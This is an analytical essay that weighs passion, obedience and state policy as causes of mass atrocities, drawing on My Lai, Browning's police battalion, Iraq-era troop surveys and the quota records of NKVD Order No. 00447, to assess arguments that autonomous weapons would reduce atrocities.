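# Do mass atrocities come from passion or from obedience and policy? The evidence, and what it means for autonomous weapons

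## The question, and why it matters for autonomous weapons

A mass atrocity is the deliberate killing of many civilians or prisoners who pose no threat, in one massacre or over a whole campaign. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Supporters argue that because machines feel neither fear nor anger, they would commit fewer atrocities than soldiers do. Whether that follows depends on why people commit atrocities.

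The question is difficult because atrocities can happen in different ways. In one case, a company storms a position, loses several men, and kills the prisoners it has just taken minutes after the shooting stops. No officer planned the killing, and on a quieter day the same soldiers might have marched the prisoners to the rear. In another case, a unit that has seen no fighting drives in trucks to a quiet village and shoots the inhabitants whose names appear on a list. Somebody had to compile the list and assign the trucks, but the shooters need not be angry with anyone.

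The U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Ordinary Soldiers* uses court records to describe a case from early October 1941 that resembles the village shooting. Three company commanders in a German army battalion received the same order to shoot civilians. One complied immediately, and another reportedly refused. The third tried to ignore the order, and when it came again in writing, he told his first sergeant to conduct the shootings and retreated to his office. The battalion was on security duty in the rear, before the Soviet partisan campaign had begun, so the heat of battle does not explain what happened.

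### Passion, obedience and policy

Explanations of atrocity fall roughly into three groups. On the passion account, atrocities happen mainly because fear, anger, hatred or a desire for revenge overwhelms the killers' restraint. On the obedience account, ordinary people kill mainly because an authority or their own unit expects them to. On the policy account, large atrocities happen mainly because leaders choose them as a means to an end.

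Passion, obedience and policy answer different questions, though writers often treat them as rival explanations. Passion concerns what the killers felt, obedience why they went along, and policy who decided. A single event can therefore fit all three, as the massacre at My Lai in South Vietnam does. On 16 March 1968 the American infantrymen of Charlie Company killed the old men, women and children they found in the hamlet. Unofficial counts of the dead ran as high as 500. *The My Lai Massacre* (Kelman and Hamilton, 1989) contains evidence for each explanation.

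The My Lai massacre offers evidence of passion, obedience and policy. The company had lost men to mines and booby traps without ever meeting the enemy in the battle it expected. The day before the massacre, it held an emotional funeral for a sergeant killed by a booby trap. Its captain, Ernest Medina, gave the next day's orders at the end of the funeral, when many of the men wanted revenge. There is also clear evidence of obedience. Lieutenant William Calley told a private, Paul Meadlo, that he wanted a group of villagers dead, and began firing. Meadlo fired too, crying as he did so. Policy was present in a looser form. Officers had told the troops that anyone in the village after seven in the morning would be Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas, and the army measured success by the "body count" of enemy dead. Whether anyone above Calley ordered the killing of the inhabitants remains disputed.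 The officer who planned the operation seems to have issued no written orders, and he died in action that June.

Kelman and Hamilton nevertheless argue that the main causes of massacres like My Lai lie in the policy process. They call these sanctioned massacres, meaning indiscriminate violence by military or paramilitary personnel against defenceless civilians during an officially sanctioned campaign. In their view, rage at the scene is more a result of the violence than its cause, and it helps keep the killers going by giving them a justification for what they are already doing. One of their reasons is that many central figures in the murder of Europe's Jews, such as Adolf Eichmann, seem to have felt no passionate hatred of Jews.

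The finding that official policy instigates these killings is partly built into the definition, which covers only killings that occur within an official campaign. My Lai also fits the ranking less well than the Holocaust does. Charlie Company wanted revenge before the killing began, and Kelman and Hamilton accept that nobody deliberately planned massacres of that kind. On their reading, American policy created an atmosphere in which commanders treated rural Vietnamese as expendable.

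### Frenzy and policy

The historian Christopher Browning sorts the same material differently in *Ordinary Men* (2024), a study, first published in 1992, of a German police battalion that murdered Jews in occupied Poland. He separates "battlefield frenzy" from "atrocity by policy" and classes My Lai as frenzy. His other examples of frenzy are Oradour and Malmédy, where Waffen-SS troops killed French villagers and American prisoners in 1944; the Japanese rampage through Manila; and the American slaughter of prisoners and mutilation of corpses on many Pacific islands. The men in these cases had grown numb to killing, bitter about their own losses, and frustrated by a stubborn enemy. Some lost control, while others waited grimly for their first chance at revenge. Officers often tolerated such killing and sometimes encouraged it, but Browning still counts it as a breakdown of discipline because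 it did not carry out government policy.

Browning's examples of atrocity by policy are the fire-bombing of German and Japanese cities, the murderous treatment of forced labourers in German camps and factories and along the Siam-Burma railway, and the German practice of shooting a hundred civilians for each soldier killed by partisans in Yugoslavia and elsewhere in eastern Europe. The people who carry out such policies act with calculation. Browning puts the first massacre by the policemen he studied, at the Polish village of Józefów, in this class because most of the men had never fired a shot in combat or lost a comrade fighting beside them. They grew brutal afterwards, as the killing became routine, so their brutalization was an effect of the killing rather than its cause. Kelman and Hamilton conclude something similar about rage.

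Browning explains the battalion's behaviour mainly by distance. War and racial stereotypes had put the victims outside the community to which the men felt any obligation. Fire-bombing adds physical distance, since the bomber crew never sees the people it burns. An autonomous weapon would create more distance than human killers can, because nobody on the attacking side needs to be present or watching when the victims die.

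The timing of mass killings offers a rough check on whether they come from passion or from obedience and policy. Dutton, Boyanowsky and Bond (2005), in *Extreme mass homicide*, compare cases from Armenia to Rwanda and observe that military massacres typically occur during wars, while genocide and political slaughter typically come after one. Combat stress cannot directly trigger killing that begins after the combat ends, though grievances from the war may well persist.

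Two boxes are too few, all the same. Browning's own frenzy class contains officers who looked away and men who bided their time, and neither fits the picture of a sudden loss of control. The legal scholar Mark Osiel (1999), in *Obeying Orders*, distinguishes four origins of atrocity, which Cook (2001), in a review of *Obeying Orders*, sets out in Osiel's own terms:

1. Atrocity "from below", through the stimulation of violent passions among the troops.
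2. Atrocity "from above", through organised and directed campaigns of terror.
3. Atrocity by tacit connivance between higher and lower ranks, each with its own motives.
4. Atrocity by brutalization, where superiors treat their subordinates brutally to make them more aggressive in combat.

Connivance and brutalization are useful additions because in both, emotion helps drive the men who kill, and their superiors help create or release that emotion. The related term tacit permission covers a superior's hints, silence or failure to punish, which subordinates take as approval to kill. Even Osiel's description of atrocity from below allows for someone who stimulates the emotion.

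Osiel, who interviewed perpetrators and victims of Argentina's "dirty war", argues that atrocities with different origins need different remedies, a point Cook stresses. Osiel thinks the threat of prosecution matters less than how armies organise soldiers before and during combat. If he is right, a remedy that works by removing emotion should help with some of the four origins and do little about the others.

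Real events are hard to sort into these categories. The political scientist Marek Brzezinski (2024) notes in *Deviant Cohesion and Unauthorized Atrocities* that researchers often lack the data on individual motives they need to distinguish violence that serves an organisation's strategy from violence that soldiers commit for their own reasons. He therefore studied the mutilation of corpses, which American policy in Vietnam plainly forbade. Because orders could not explain the practice, he could look for personal motives, and revenge stood out. His study shows that unauthorised violence with an emotional source exists and can become common in a unit. It does not measure how much mass killing has the same source, because the victims of mutilation were already dead.

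### The argument and the rejoinder

The case for autonomous weapons that rests on emotion has a simple structure:

1. Emotions such as fear, anger and the desire for revenge cause soldiers to commit atrocities.
2. Machines have no emotions.
3. So if machines replace soldiers, they will commit fewer atrocities.

Its best-known proponent is the roboticist Ron Arkin, who also argues that machines can have better sensors and need not protect themselves. The philosopher Robert Sparrow builds most of *Robots and Respect* around Arkin's exchanges with his critics.

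Nobody seriously disputes that emotion causes some atrocities, but the argument that autonomous weapons would commit fewer carries little weight unless "fewer" means fewer victims. If emotion accounts for many small killings and policy for a few enormous ones, machines could sharply cut the number of atrocities and barely change the number of dead. Emotion can also hold soldiers back, and a machine without anger would lack that restraint too. At My Lai, Meadlo yelled at Private James Dursi to shoot the villagers in front of him, and Dursi answered, "I can't! I won't!" Another soldier, Herbert Carter, shot himself in the foot, possibly because he could bear no more.

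Critics can reply with an argument of the same length:

1. Most victims of mass atrocity die because leaders have decided on a policy of killing them.
2. Machines will carry out that policy as they would any other.
3. Some soldiers refuse, and when machines replace them, refusal disappears.

If mass atrocities come mainly from obedience and policy, autonomous weapons would leave their main cause in place and remove one obstacle to them, human refusal. Refusal here means declining, evading or openly disobeying an order to kill unlawfully.

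This argument also has weak points. The claim about most victims depends on which atrocities are counted, and *A Brutality-Based Approach to Identifying State-Led Atrocities* (Cingranelli, Mark and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers disagree about which cases belong on the list. If a list includes only state campaigns, states will be responsible for every atrocity on it. The claim that machines obey policy holds for an obedient machine, meaning an autonomous weapon that carries out whatever its controller instructs, lawful or not, but engineers might build some other kind.

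Losing the possibility of refusal matters only if refusal does some good, and there is reason to doubt that it does. Minow (2007), a legal scholar, reviewed the psychological research on obedience and conformity and concluded that ordinary soldiers are not well placed to prevent atrocity. The villagers died even though Dursi did not fire.

In principle, the law requires a soldier to disobey an order to commit a crime when its illegality is manifest, meaning that a person of ordinary sense would recognise it. Calley's defence was that he had acted on Medina's orders. Kelman and Hamilton record that in 1971 the judge at his court-martial, Colonel Reid Kennedy, told the jury that a soldier is a reasoning agent who must respond "not as a machine, but as a person". The jury convicted Calley. An army that gave the soldier's task to an obedient machine would lose this capacity to recognise a criminal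 order and refuse it.

Discipline matters to both arguments. In an epigraph to *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (2004), a survey of research on combatants by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a speaker insists that discipline, not compassion, holds the soldiers back from slaughter, and that discipline means "orders from above, that can change any day". Good discipline prevents soldiers from killing prisoners after a firefight, but it also helps them carry out an ordered massacre. Human discipline is never complete, in part because it depends on other people. Osiel (1998), in an article also titled *Obeying Orders*, traces obedience to life-threatening orders less to automatic habit than to loyalty towards comrades whose disapproval soldiers fear. An obedient machine would not need comrades to make it obey, so it would show restraint only as long as its controller did.

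### Three tests

Deciding between the argument and the rejoinder requires asking what would have happened if some part of an atrocity had been missing. Three questions matter most.

1. Would the killing have happened without the emotion?
2. Would it have happened without the order?
3. Would it have happened without willing hands?

Whether an atrocity would have happened without the soldiers' emotions matters because it helps show what autonomous weapons could prevent. Soldiers who shot prisoners minutes after a firefight probably would not have done so without emotion, so a machine in their place might have spared the prisoners. If the killing would have happened anyway, removing emotion changes little. Units that killed without having fought provide the best evidence on this question, because researchers can rule out combat rage without inferring what the killers felt.

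In the second question, "order" has to include tacit permission, or the term will exclude most of what happened at My Lai. If killing stops when there is no order or hint of one, the decisive cause lies with the people who would be giving an autonomous weapon its instructions.

The argument for autonomous weapons tends to overlook whether atrocities depend on people willing to carry them out, and the rejoinder to it needs an answer to that question. In October 1941, three men in a German battalion received the same order and responded differently, which makes the case useful evidence. One commander would not do the shooting himself but passed the job to a sergeant, so his reluctance delayed the killing without stopping it. Refusal saves lives only when the person giving the order cannot easily find someone else to carry it out, and an autonomous weapon always provides a replacement.

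The historical record doesn't answer any of these questions directly, and it is biased. After the Second World War, perpetrators most often said that they had followed orders, and Browning notes that defendants in trial after trial insisted they would have been killed for disobeying. Defendants have every reason to claim they were ordered to kill, so their testimony exaggerates obedience. Superiors, however, have reason to hide their orders. Since the Nuremberg trials, criminal orders have tended to be given through what the publisher's summary of Osiel calls "winks and nods", so courts and historians may see a massacre that looks like the idea of the men who carried it out.

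## How fear and anger in combat lead to killing, and where that explanation stops

The passion account is strongest for massacres that begin in a fight, such as the killing of prisoners just after a position falls. The sociologist Randall Collins explains in detail how this happens, starting from the claim that people are bad at violence.

### Forward panic

Collins (2009), in *Micro and Macro Causes of Violence*, uses photographs, video recordings, interviews and physiological evidence to argue that the dominant emotion in a violent confrontation is tension, which sometimes rises to paralysing fear. Most people in a confrontation do little or nothing, and those who do shoot or punch often miss, or hit bystanders or their own side. Soldiers and police officers shoot much more accurately on a range than in combat. Anger usually produces only bluster, and Collins warns that observers who see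 it can overestimate it as a cause. Collins (2017), in *Two violent trajectories on the micro-macro continuum*, adds that people may look angry while a conflict builds up, but their faces show tension and fear at the moment they become violent.

Anyone who succeeds at violence has therefore found a way around this tension, most often by attacking someone weak. Collins calls one extreme form of attacking the weak a "forward panic". It has four steps:

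1. Tension builds during a chase or a long confrontation in battle, and the soldiers have no way to release it.
2. The other side suddenly becomes weak. Its members fall down, retreat in confusion, get stuck in a crush of bodies or stop resisting.
3. The attackers rush at them. The tension that had held the attackers back now drives them on, while the victims become passive.
4. The attackers get caught up in the rhythm of their own violence. For a time they cannot stop firing or beating, and they go on long after resistance has ended, until the rush is spent.

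*Reviewing Violence*, in The Strategy Bridge, quotes Collins's use of "flight to the front", a phrase from Ardant du Picq, a nineteenth-century French officer who wrote about men in battle. The phrase refers to attackers who are in something like a panic but run towards the enemy.

Historians can check a massacre against this sequence. A forward panic should begin when and where one side in a tense confrontation gives way, and it should last minutes or hours. The victims should be whoever is close and helpless, such as fleeing or surrendering soldiers. Collins says that attackers who cannot find a retreating enemy may kill civilians in the area instead. Forward panic does not explain a massacre if the killers worked from a list, drove to a village where nobody had resisted, or came back the next morning to finish.

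Writers sometimes apply the idea to killing that lasted longer than its time limit. *Why we fight* (2008), a review of Collins's book on violence, gives My Lai and Nanking as examples. The killing at My Lai was short enough to fit, at about four hours according to the *Introduction* to *Emotions and Mass Atrocity*. But Japanese troops went on killing prisoners and civilians for weeks after they captured Nanking, then the Chinese capital, in December 1937. A panic might explain the first hours after the defences collapsed, but not the weeks that followed.

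Guerrilla wars seem especially likely to produce this kind of violence. A scholar interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Evil in the making* (2015) says that victorious soldiers often fall into a "triumphant rage", and that such rampages happen all the time in guerrilla warfare. One reason, Collins's later article suggests, is that guerrillas set off a bomb or spring an ambush and then hide in nearby houses, where the troops who counter-attack find civilians.

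Forward panic is the strongest argument for replacing soldiers with machines, because a machine has no tension to release. But Collins also believes that tension prevents most violence, and an autonomous weapon would lack that restraint too. He notes that soldiers who operate artillery, rockets and aerial bombs shirk less and cause more casualties than soldiers who fire guns at people in front of them, because they are spared a direct confrontation.

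### What American troops in Iraq reported

The US Army has tried to measure how anger and combat affect soldiers' treatment of civilians. Its Mental Health Advisory Team surveyed troops in Iraq between August and October 2006 and, at the request of commanders there, examined their ethical conduct for the first time (Harben 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). The sample was 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

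The questions about the troops' own conduct covered insulting or cursing at non-combatants, damaging or destroying private property "when it was not necessary", and hitting or kicking a non-combatant when it was not necessary. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) explains that the army's researchers kept the wording somewhat subjective to encourage honest answers.

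About 10% of the soldiers and Marines surveyed admitted mistreating non-combatants, either by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report this as soldiers with low levels. Arkin quotes both findings in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, where he argues for armed robots. Warner and colleagues give higher figures for the soldiers alone, 13% for damaging property and 6% for hitting or kicking, and the published accounts do not explain the difference. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that the troops had not acted on their angry thoughts and mistreated anyone, which contradicts the 10% who admitted doing so in the survey.

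Even if anger caused the whole difference between the two groups, it would not account for most of the abuse. Suppose a third of soldiers were very angry and mistreated civilians at twice the rate of the others. If they had behaved like the others, the total would have fallen by a quarter. More generally, if a proportion *p* of soldiers is very angry and anger doubles the rate, removing its effect reduces the total by *p*/(1 + *p*), which is at most half even if every soldier is very angry. The comparison group had low anger rather than none, so the true effect of anger could be larger, but the survey data are not enough to tell how much larger.

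Anger is also hard to separate from what soldiers had been through. In the survey, violation rates were nearly double among soldiers who had seen heavy combat and among those who screened positive for a mental health problem, and many soldiers probably belonged to more than one of these groups. Losing a teammate was linked to more violations, as the revenge explanation predicts.

Two later studies tried to separate these influences. Warner and colleagues analysed answers from 421 soldiers in one infantry brigade. Soldiers who screened positive for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had about four times the odds of mistreating non-combatants, but PTSD made no difference once the researchers accounted for combat exposure and other factors. Each extra point on their combat exposure scale, which ran from 0 to 45, still multiplied the odds by 1.07, so ten extra points roughly doubled them.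 Only 28 soldiers admitted mistreatment, and the analysis did not include anger.

In *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*, Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013) found that aggression was more strongly associated with unethical conduct (a coefficient of 0.30) than witnessing atrocities (0.14), fighting (0.13) or PTSD (0.04). This is some of the better statistical support for the passion account, but unethical conduct such as kicking a civilian is itself aggressive, so the measures of aggression and unethical conduct may partly capture the same thing.

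Anger can also result from violence, as Kelman and Hamilton argued about rage in massacres. *The impact of reported direct and indirect killing on mental health symptoms* (2010), a study of 2,797 American soldiers returning from Iraq, found that those who reported killing, or being responsible for a killing, were more likely to have problems with anger afterwards. The link remained when the researchers controlled for combat exposure. Surveys that measure anger and misconduct at the same time cannot show which came first.

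Commanders' expectations also seem to matter. Collins thinks armies can put soldiers on their guard against forward panic, and Warner and colleagues tested something close to that. Unit leaders in the brigade held 60- to 90-minute discussions using film clips, including a scene of soldiers attacking villagers in a rage. Before the training, 13.6% of 397 soldiers reported unnecessary damage to property. Three to four months after it, 5.0% of a second group of 421 did. Reports of hitting or kicking fell from 6.1% to 3.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. These declines came even though the second group had, on several measures, seen more combat, which is one of the main predictors of misconduct.

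The study had no randomised control group, and the training may have taught some soldiers what not to admit. Still, if a short discussion with a superior can reduce abuse among troops under this much stress, combat emotion does not determine how they behave.

None of this evidence is about massacres. The survey did not ask soldiers whether they had unlawfully killed anyone, and the causes of kicking a civilian may differ from the causes of shooting a hundred. A 1975 study of Vietnam by Strayer and Ellenhorn, which Arkin also cites, comes closer. It found that all the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants. The share rises steeply with combat, but it counts witnesses and murderers together, and men in heavy combat had more opportunity to be either.

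### Fighters who enjoy killing

Emotions other than fear and anger also matter. Some fighters say they enjoyed killing, and psychologists use the term appetitive aggression for violence that the perpetrator finds fascinating, arousing or thrilling in itself. *Relations among appetitive aggression, post-traumatic stress and motives for demobilization*, a study of former Colombian combatants, distinguishes it from reactive aggression, which responds to a threat or provocation, and from instrumental aggression, which serves a goal such as status.

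*Combat high or traumatic stress* (Köbach, Schaal and Elbert, 2015) interviewed 213 former members of armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Violent offending was associated with appetitive aggression, the enjoyment of violence, but not with symptoms of traumatic stress. *Violent Offending Promotes Appetitive Aggression Rather than Posttraumatic Stress* repeated the study with former combatants in Burundi and reported the same pattern. *Appetitive Aggression as a Resilience Factor against Trauma Disorders*, a study of German veterans of the Second World War, concluded that most combatants know the feeling. It also repeats an older description of combat in which the speaker compares the exhilaration to a first deer hunt.

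These accounts are hard to reconcile with Collins's frightened and incompetent fighters. Repetition may explain the difference. In *Aggression inoculates against PTSD symptom severity*, another study of armed groups in eastern Congo, former child soldiers and other ex-combatants say that violence frightened them at first but gradually came to seem normal with repeated experience. If so, pleasure in killing cannot explain why most people kill for the first time. Browning similarly found that the German policemen he studied grew brutal after they had begun shooting.

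In the passion account, appetitive aggression is a better candidate than anger for explaining cruelty in a long campaign, because rage fades but someone who enjoys killing has a reason to go on after the battle is over. Like anger, this enjoyment would disappear if machines did the killing.

This evidence is limited because the researchers interviewed people about violence they had committed, often years earlier, and many had belonged to groups in which killing was routine. The interviews show that enjoyment and violence are associated, but not how many victims would have lived if the killers had disliked killing. A fighter who enjoys killing can still do it only if he has access to victims and his superiors do not stop him. Abuse that people commit for their own gain or pleasure because nobody prevents it is called opportunistic violence, and how much of it occurs depends partly on what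 commanders allow.

### The problem of scale

The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver used a short calculation to argue that rage cannot explain the Holocaust. In *Destroying the Innocent with a Clear Conscience* (1980), they took Kristallnacht, the attacks on Jews across Germany on 9 and 10 November 1938, as their example of mob violence, and put its toll at about 100 deaths. At 100 deaths a day, killing six million people would take:

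6,000,000 ÷ 100 = 60,000 days, or about 164 years

Sabini and Silver say that killing six million Jews at the rate of Kristallnacht would have taken nearly 200 years. The website Holocaust Denial on Trial puts the toll of Kristallnacht at a minimum of 91, and at 91 deaths a day it would have taken about 180 years. Germany and its collaborators killed most of their Jewish victims in the four years after the invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, at an average of roughly 4,000 a day.

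Sabini and Silver then argue that nobody stays furious for nearly that long. Emotions fade, and they can also change direction, as when a mob takes pity on a child. Destroying a whole people requires killing the children too, so it needs killers who will carry on whatever they feel that day. In Sabini and Silver's view, that took a bureaucracy and obedience to authority rather than an angry mob.

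The calculation is weaker than the argument it supports, partly because its death toll is too low. *The November Pogrom 1938* notes that 91 was an early official estimate, and that the attackers caused far more deaths than people first assumed. If the true number were 1,000, the same calculation would give about 16 years, which is still four times too long but no longer looks absurd.

Kristallnacht is also poor evidence of what an angry crowd can do. The Jewish Museum Berlin's *9 November 1938/"Kristallnacht"* warns that the word "pogrom" can mislead, because it suggests violence that ordinary people started and hides the state's central role in planning and directing the attacks. An American diplomat, quoted by Holocaust Denial on Trial, reported seeing SS men and stormtroopers out of uniform, carrying hammers, axes and incendiary bombs. Emotion had some part in it. A University of Glasgow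 paper notes that antisemitic violence had already been rising for months, and that fear of war during the Sudeten crisis made it worse. But if the state directed the attacks, the death toll partly reflects what the organisers wanted that night, which included arresting more than 20,000 men and sending them to concentration camps, so it does not show the most that enraged people could have killed.

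There is no fixed limit on how many people crowds can kill in a day, because they can form in many towns at once. In Rwanda in 1994, organisers drew on fear and hatred, and killers murdered hundreds of thousands of people in about a hundred days.

Even if six million deaths had come from many short massacres driven by passion, instead of one endless riot, the killing would have depended mostly on organisation. At 500 deaths each, the highest unofficial count for My Lai, it would have taken 12,000 massacres, or about eight a day for four years. Each would have needed its own build-up and sudden collapse of tension, so someone would have had to keep bringing enraged soldiers and helpless victims together on schedule.

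The better reply to Sabini and Silver is that they chose the wrong emotion. *Emotional Sources of Intergroup Atrocities* proposes that genocide "is not cold; it is cruelly heartfelt". Its main examples are collective hate, which comes from the belief that another group is evil by nature, and collective angst, which is fear for the future of one's own group. Both depend on beliefs, so they can last much longer than the rush that follows a firefight. This proposal is hard to test because people who hate a group and people who merely obey may kill in the same way.

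Intense public emotion also tends to fade, though more slowly than panic. In a later book, Collins describes about three months of nationalism and hysteria in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Mass killing that lasts for years would need someone to keep renewing the emotion, or an organisation that could continue without it.

Emotion might also start killing that an organisation then continues. Dutton and colleagues observe that genocide typically follows a war, which fits this possibility because fear and humiliation from the war could shape what leaders decide afterwards. In that case the leaders' emotions would matter most, and the men who carry out their orders may be bored, reluctant or drunk.

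## Why leaders choose mass killing

On the policy account, mass killing begins with a decision by leaders. In its simplest form, that decision has four parts:

1. Leaders want something badly, such as victory, territory or safety from their rivals.
2. They try or consider other ways of getting it, and conclude that these will not work.
3. They expect killing to cost them little.
4. They give the order, and an organisation carries it out.

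The best-known version of the strategic explanation comes from the political scientist Benjamin Valentino. In *Final Solutions*, he argues that the push for mass killing usually comes from a small group of powerful leaders, who use it to reach their most important goals, counter threats to their power and solve their hardest problems. They can often do this without active support from the rest of society. If he is right, the amount of hatred in a country is a poor predictor of mass killing, and the goals and fears of a few leaders are a better one.

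Valentino's definition of mass killing requires at least 50,000 deaths within five years. The victims need not belong to one ethnic group, so he can compare genocide with the killing of political opponents or of villagers in a guerrilla war.

### Guerrillas, long wars and annexation

*Draining the Sea* (2004), which Valentino wrote with Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay, tests part of this theory on 147 wars from 1945 to 2000. They examined why some wars lead to the intentional killing of large numbers of civilians, and found strong evidence that mass killing is often a calculated strategy of governments fighting major guerrilla insurgencies. The title refers to Mao Zedong's comparison of guerrillas to fish that swim in the sea of the people.

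Guerrillas are hard to defeat directly, and they often depend on local civilians for supplies and other support, much more than conventional armies do. A government that cannot catch the fighters can still reach the villagers who feed them, which gives it a reason to attack those villagers instead. If so, the danger to civilians should grow with the help they give the guerrillas and with the threat the guerrillas pose.

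The link between guerrilla war and mass killing does not by itself favour policy over passion, because Collins also expects guerrilla wars to produce rampages. The two explanations differ on where and when the killing should happen. Killing chosen as a strategy should target districts that support the guerrillas, even where the troops have lost nobody, while killing out of rage should follow ambushes. Comparing whole wars cannot show which of these happened, so researchers need evidence from within a war, such as the dates of massacres or the orders behind them.

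Another political scientist, Alexander Downes, argues in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* that governments at war target civilians in two situations. The first is a war of attrition so long and costly that they are desperate to win it and to save lives on their own side. The second is a war in which they intend to conquer and annex territory. Autocracies and democracies can both find themselves in either situation, and Downes concludes in *Targeting Civilians in War* that democracies have proved especially likely to target civilians when desperate.

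American-led forces killed civilians in Iraq in 1991 and 2003, but Downes maintains that they did not aim to. He attributes this restraint to their quick victories over much weaker opponents, which meant they never had to choose between their norms and winning. He is uncertain whether they would show the same restraint against a stronger enemy.

Autonomous weapons could weaken one of Downes's two causes. If machines did more of the fighting, fewer soldiers would die, and a government would have less reason to attack civilians to save its own troops. A government that wanted to empty a conquered province would still have its reason to attack them.

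Leaders also need to believe that killing civilians will work. Scholars of insurgency commonly hold that indiscriminate violence alienates the population, but Downes argues in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* that some governments have defeated insurgents this way. He studies the British campaign in the Second Anglo-Boer War (1899–1902), in which the army burned farms and held Boer families in camps, where thousands died of disease and hunger. The policy account does not depend on who is right, since leaders can choose a strategy that fails.

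### Order No. 00447

Studies of many wars show when governments tend to kill civilians, but they do not show individual leaders deciding to do it. Stalin's government left records of such decisions. On 30 July 1937 Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the NKVD, the Soviet security police, signed Order No. 00447 against "former kulaks, criminals, and other anti-Soviet elements". The government had deported large numbers of kulaks, its term for better-off peasants, in 1930 while forcing farmers into collective farms.

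*The Great Terror*, a chapter of Jansen and Petrov's biography of Yezhov, traces the order to Stalin's expectation of war. He feared that a "fifth column" of enemies at home would help an invader, and he wanted to destroy its possible supporters. Officials had also been warning for months about deported peasants who left their places of exile and mixed with free workers or joined gangs around the cities.

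Yezhov's first proposals were much milder. On 8 April 1937 he wrote to Stalin that more than 60,000 people left the camps and prisons each month, that the NKVD found jobs for at most 7,000 of them, and that those without work went back to crime. He suggested pressing factories to hire former prisoners, and adding up to three years to the sentences of prisoners who "have not reformed". Less than three months later, on 2 July, Stalin told regional party and police chiefs to register the kulaks and criminals who had returned home, so that the most hostile could be shot. The government can hardly have tried Yezhov's first plan and seen it fail in that time.

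The regional chiefs had five days to send in their numbers. Nikita Khrushchev, who then led the party in Moscow, reported that his officials had registered 41,305 people in the province, 8,500 of them for execution. On 16 July Yezhov met regional NKVD chiefs to discuss the quotas. According to one of them, Yezhov said that some innocent people would inevitably die too. According to two other sources, he said that an extra thousand executions were "not such a big deal".

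Much of the evidence about this meeting comes from men whom the NKVD later arrested and interrogated. Jansen and Petrov show that one of them, Sergei Mironov, was wrong about the fate of several colleagues. Witnesses also disagree about the mood. Mironov described chiefs who left depressed, while another participant described them trying to outdo each other with larger numbers.

The order itself is much firmer evidence. Orton (2023), in *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)*, gives a nearly complete text. Yezhov divided the victims into two categories, the "most active", whom the NKVD was to shoot, and the rest, whom it was to imprison for eight to ten years. He set a figure in each category for almost every republic and region, and also ordered 10,000 executions among people already in the camps. The procedure was as follows:

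1. NKVD officers collected incriminating material on each person and drew up arrest lists, which the regional chief approved.
2. A local "operational group" made the arrests and carried out a "swift and simplified" investigation.
3. A troika, or three-man tribunal, decided the sentence. It usually consisted of the regional NKVD chief, the party secretary and the prosecutor.
4. Officers carried out the executions, keeping the time and place secret.
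5. The region reported its progress to Moscow every five days.

In practice the tribunal offered almost no protection. The historian Paul Gregory writes in a chapter also titled *The Great Terror* that the accused did not appear before the troika, had no defender and could not appeal. Interrogators most often got confessions by torture, and a confession was enough to convict. On 9 October 1937 the Leningrad troika sentenced 658 people to death. If its members worked for ten hours, they spent less than a minute on each case.

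The day after Yezhov signed the order, the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, approved it and gave the NKVD 75 million roubles to carry it out, including 25 million for rail transport. It told the army to call up 240 reserve officers to help guard the new camps and the health ministry to supply 150 doctors. The prisoners were going to cut timber, so it also told the forestry ministry to send ten leading specialists.

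Combat emotion cannot explain a killing that officials planned in this way. The shooters were not reacting to an ambush, and the NKVD identified many of the victims from old files. Gregory adds that the officers often drank themselves into a stupor before the shooting, which suggests that they had to suppress their feelings to carry it out.

### How the quotas grew

Regional chiefs could go below their quotas without asking. They needed Yezhov's permission to exceed them, but he invited them to send requests with reasons, and many asked for more. *Great Terror in Gorky Region* (2016), from the Bukovsky Archive, an online collection of Soviet documents, translates a coded telegram that the region's party secretary, Yuly Kaganovich, sent Stalin on 4 February 1938. Kaganovich reported that the troika had sentenced 9,600 people and used up its quota, and he asked for another 3,000 executions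 and 2,000 arrests, and more time.

The Politburo granted such requests in batches. Its resolution of 31 January 1938, translated in the archive's *Dealing with "Anti-Soviet Elements"* (2017), raised the limits for 22 republics and regions. It allowed 8,000 more executions in the Far East alone. The execution figures in this translation add up to 45,000, while Jansen and Petrov give 48,000.

The operation was meant to last four months but continued until November 1938. The initial quotas in the table below match those in The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov's initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937*. The final figures come from Jansen and Petrov.

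| Sentence | Initial quota | Final number | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 75,950 | 386,798 | 5.1 times |
| Camp or prison | 193,000 | 380,599 | 2.0 times |
| Total | 268,950 | 767,397 | 2.9 times |

The share of victims the troikas sentenced to death also rose, from a planned 28% to 50%. Gregory puts the number of people shot under the order at 681,000, but that is close to the total for all the campaigns of the terror, including separate operations against Poles, Germans and other national minorities.

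Omsk, in western Siberia, started with a quota of 1,000 executions. Its NKVD chief, E. P. Salyn, reportedly objected to the quotas at the July meeting in Moscow. His superiors dismissed him on 23 July, and the NKVD arrested him on 10 August. By 10 December, under his successors, Omsk had condemned 11,050 people to death. The new chief wrote to ask Yezhov to approve the 50 death sentences that exceeded the latest quota.

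Officials had strong reasons to ask for higher limits. Gregory argues that regional leaders feared that keeping to the original limits would look like "bureaucratic inertia", or even mark them as enemies. In October 1937 Yezhov told the new chief in Smolensk that it was "better too far than not far enough". Regions also competed with each other. When NKVD officers in Western Siberia learned that their province ranked second in the country for eliminating enemies, the mood, according to one of them, "reached ecstasy".

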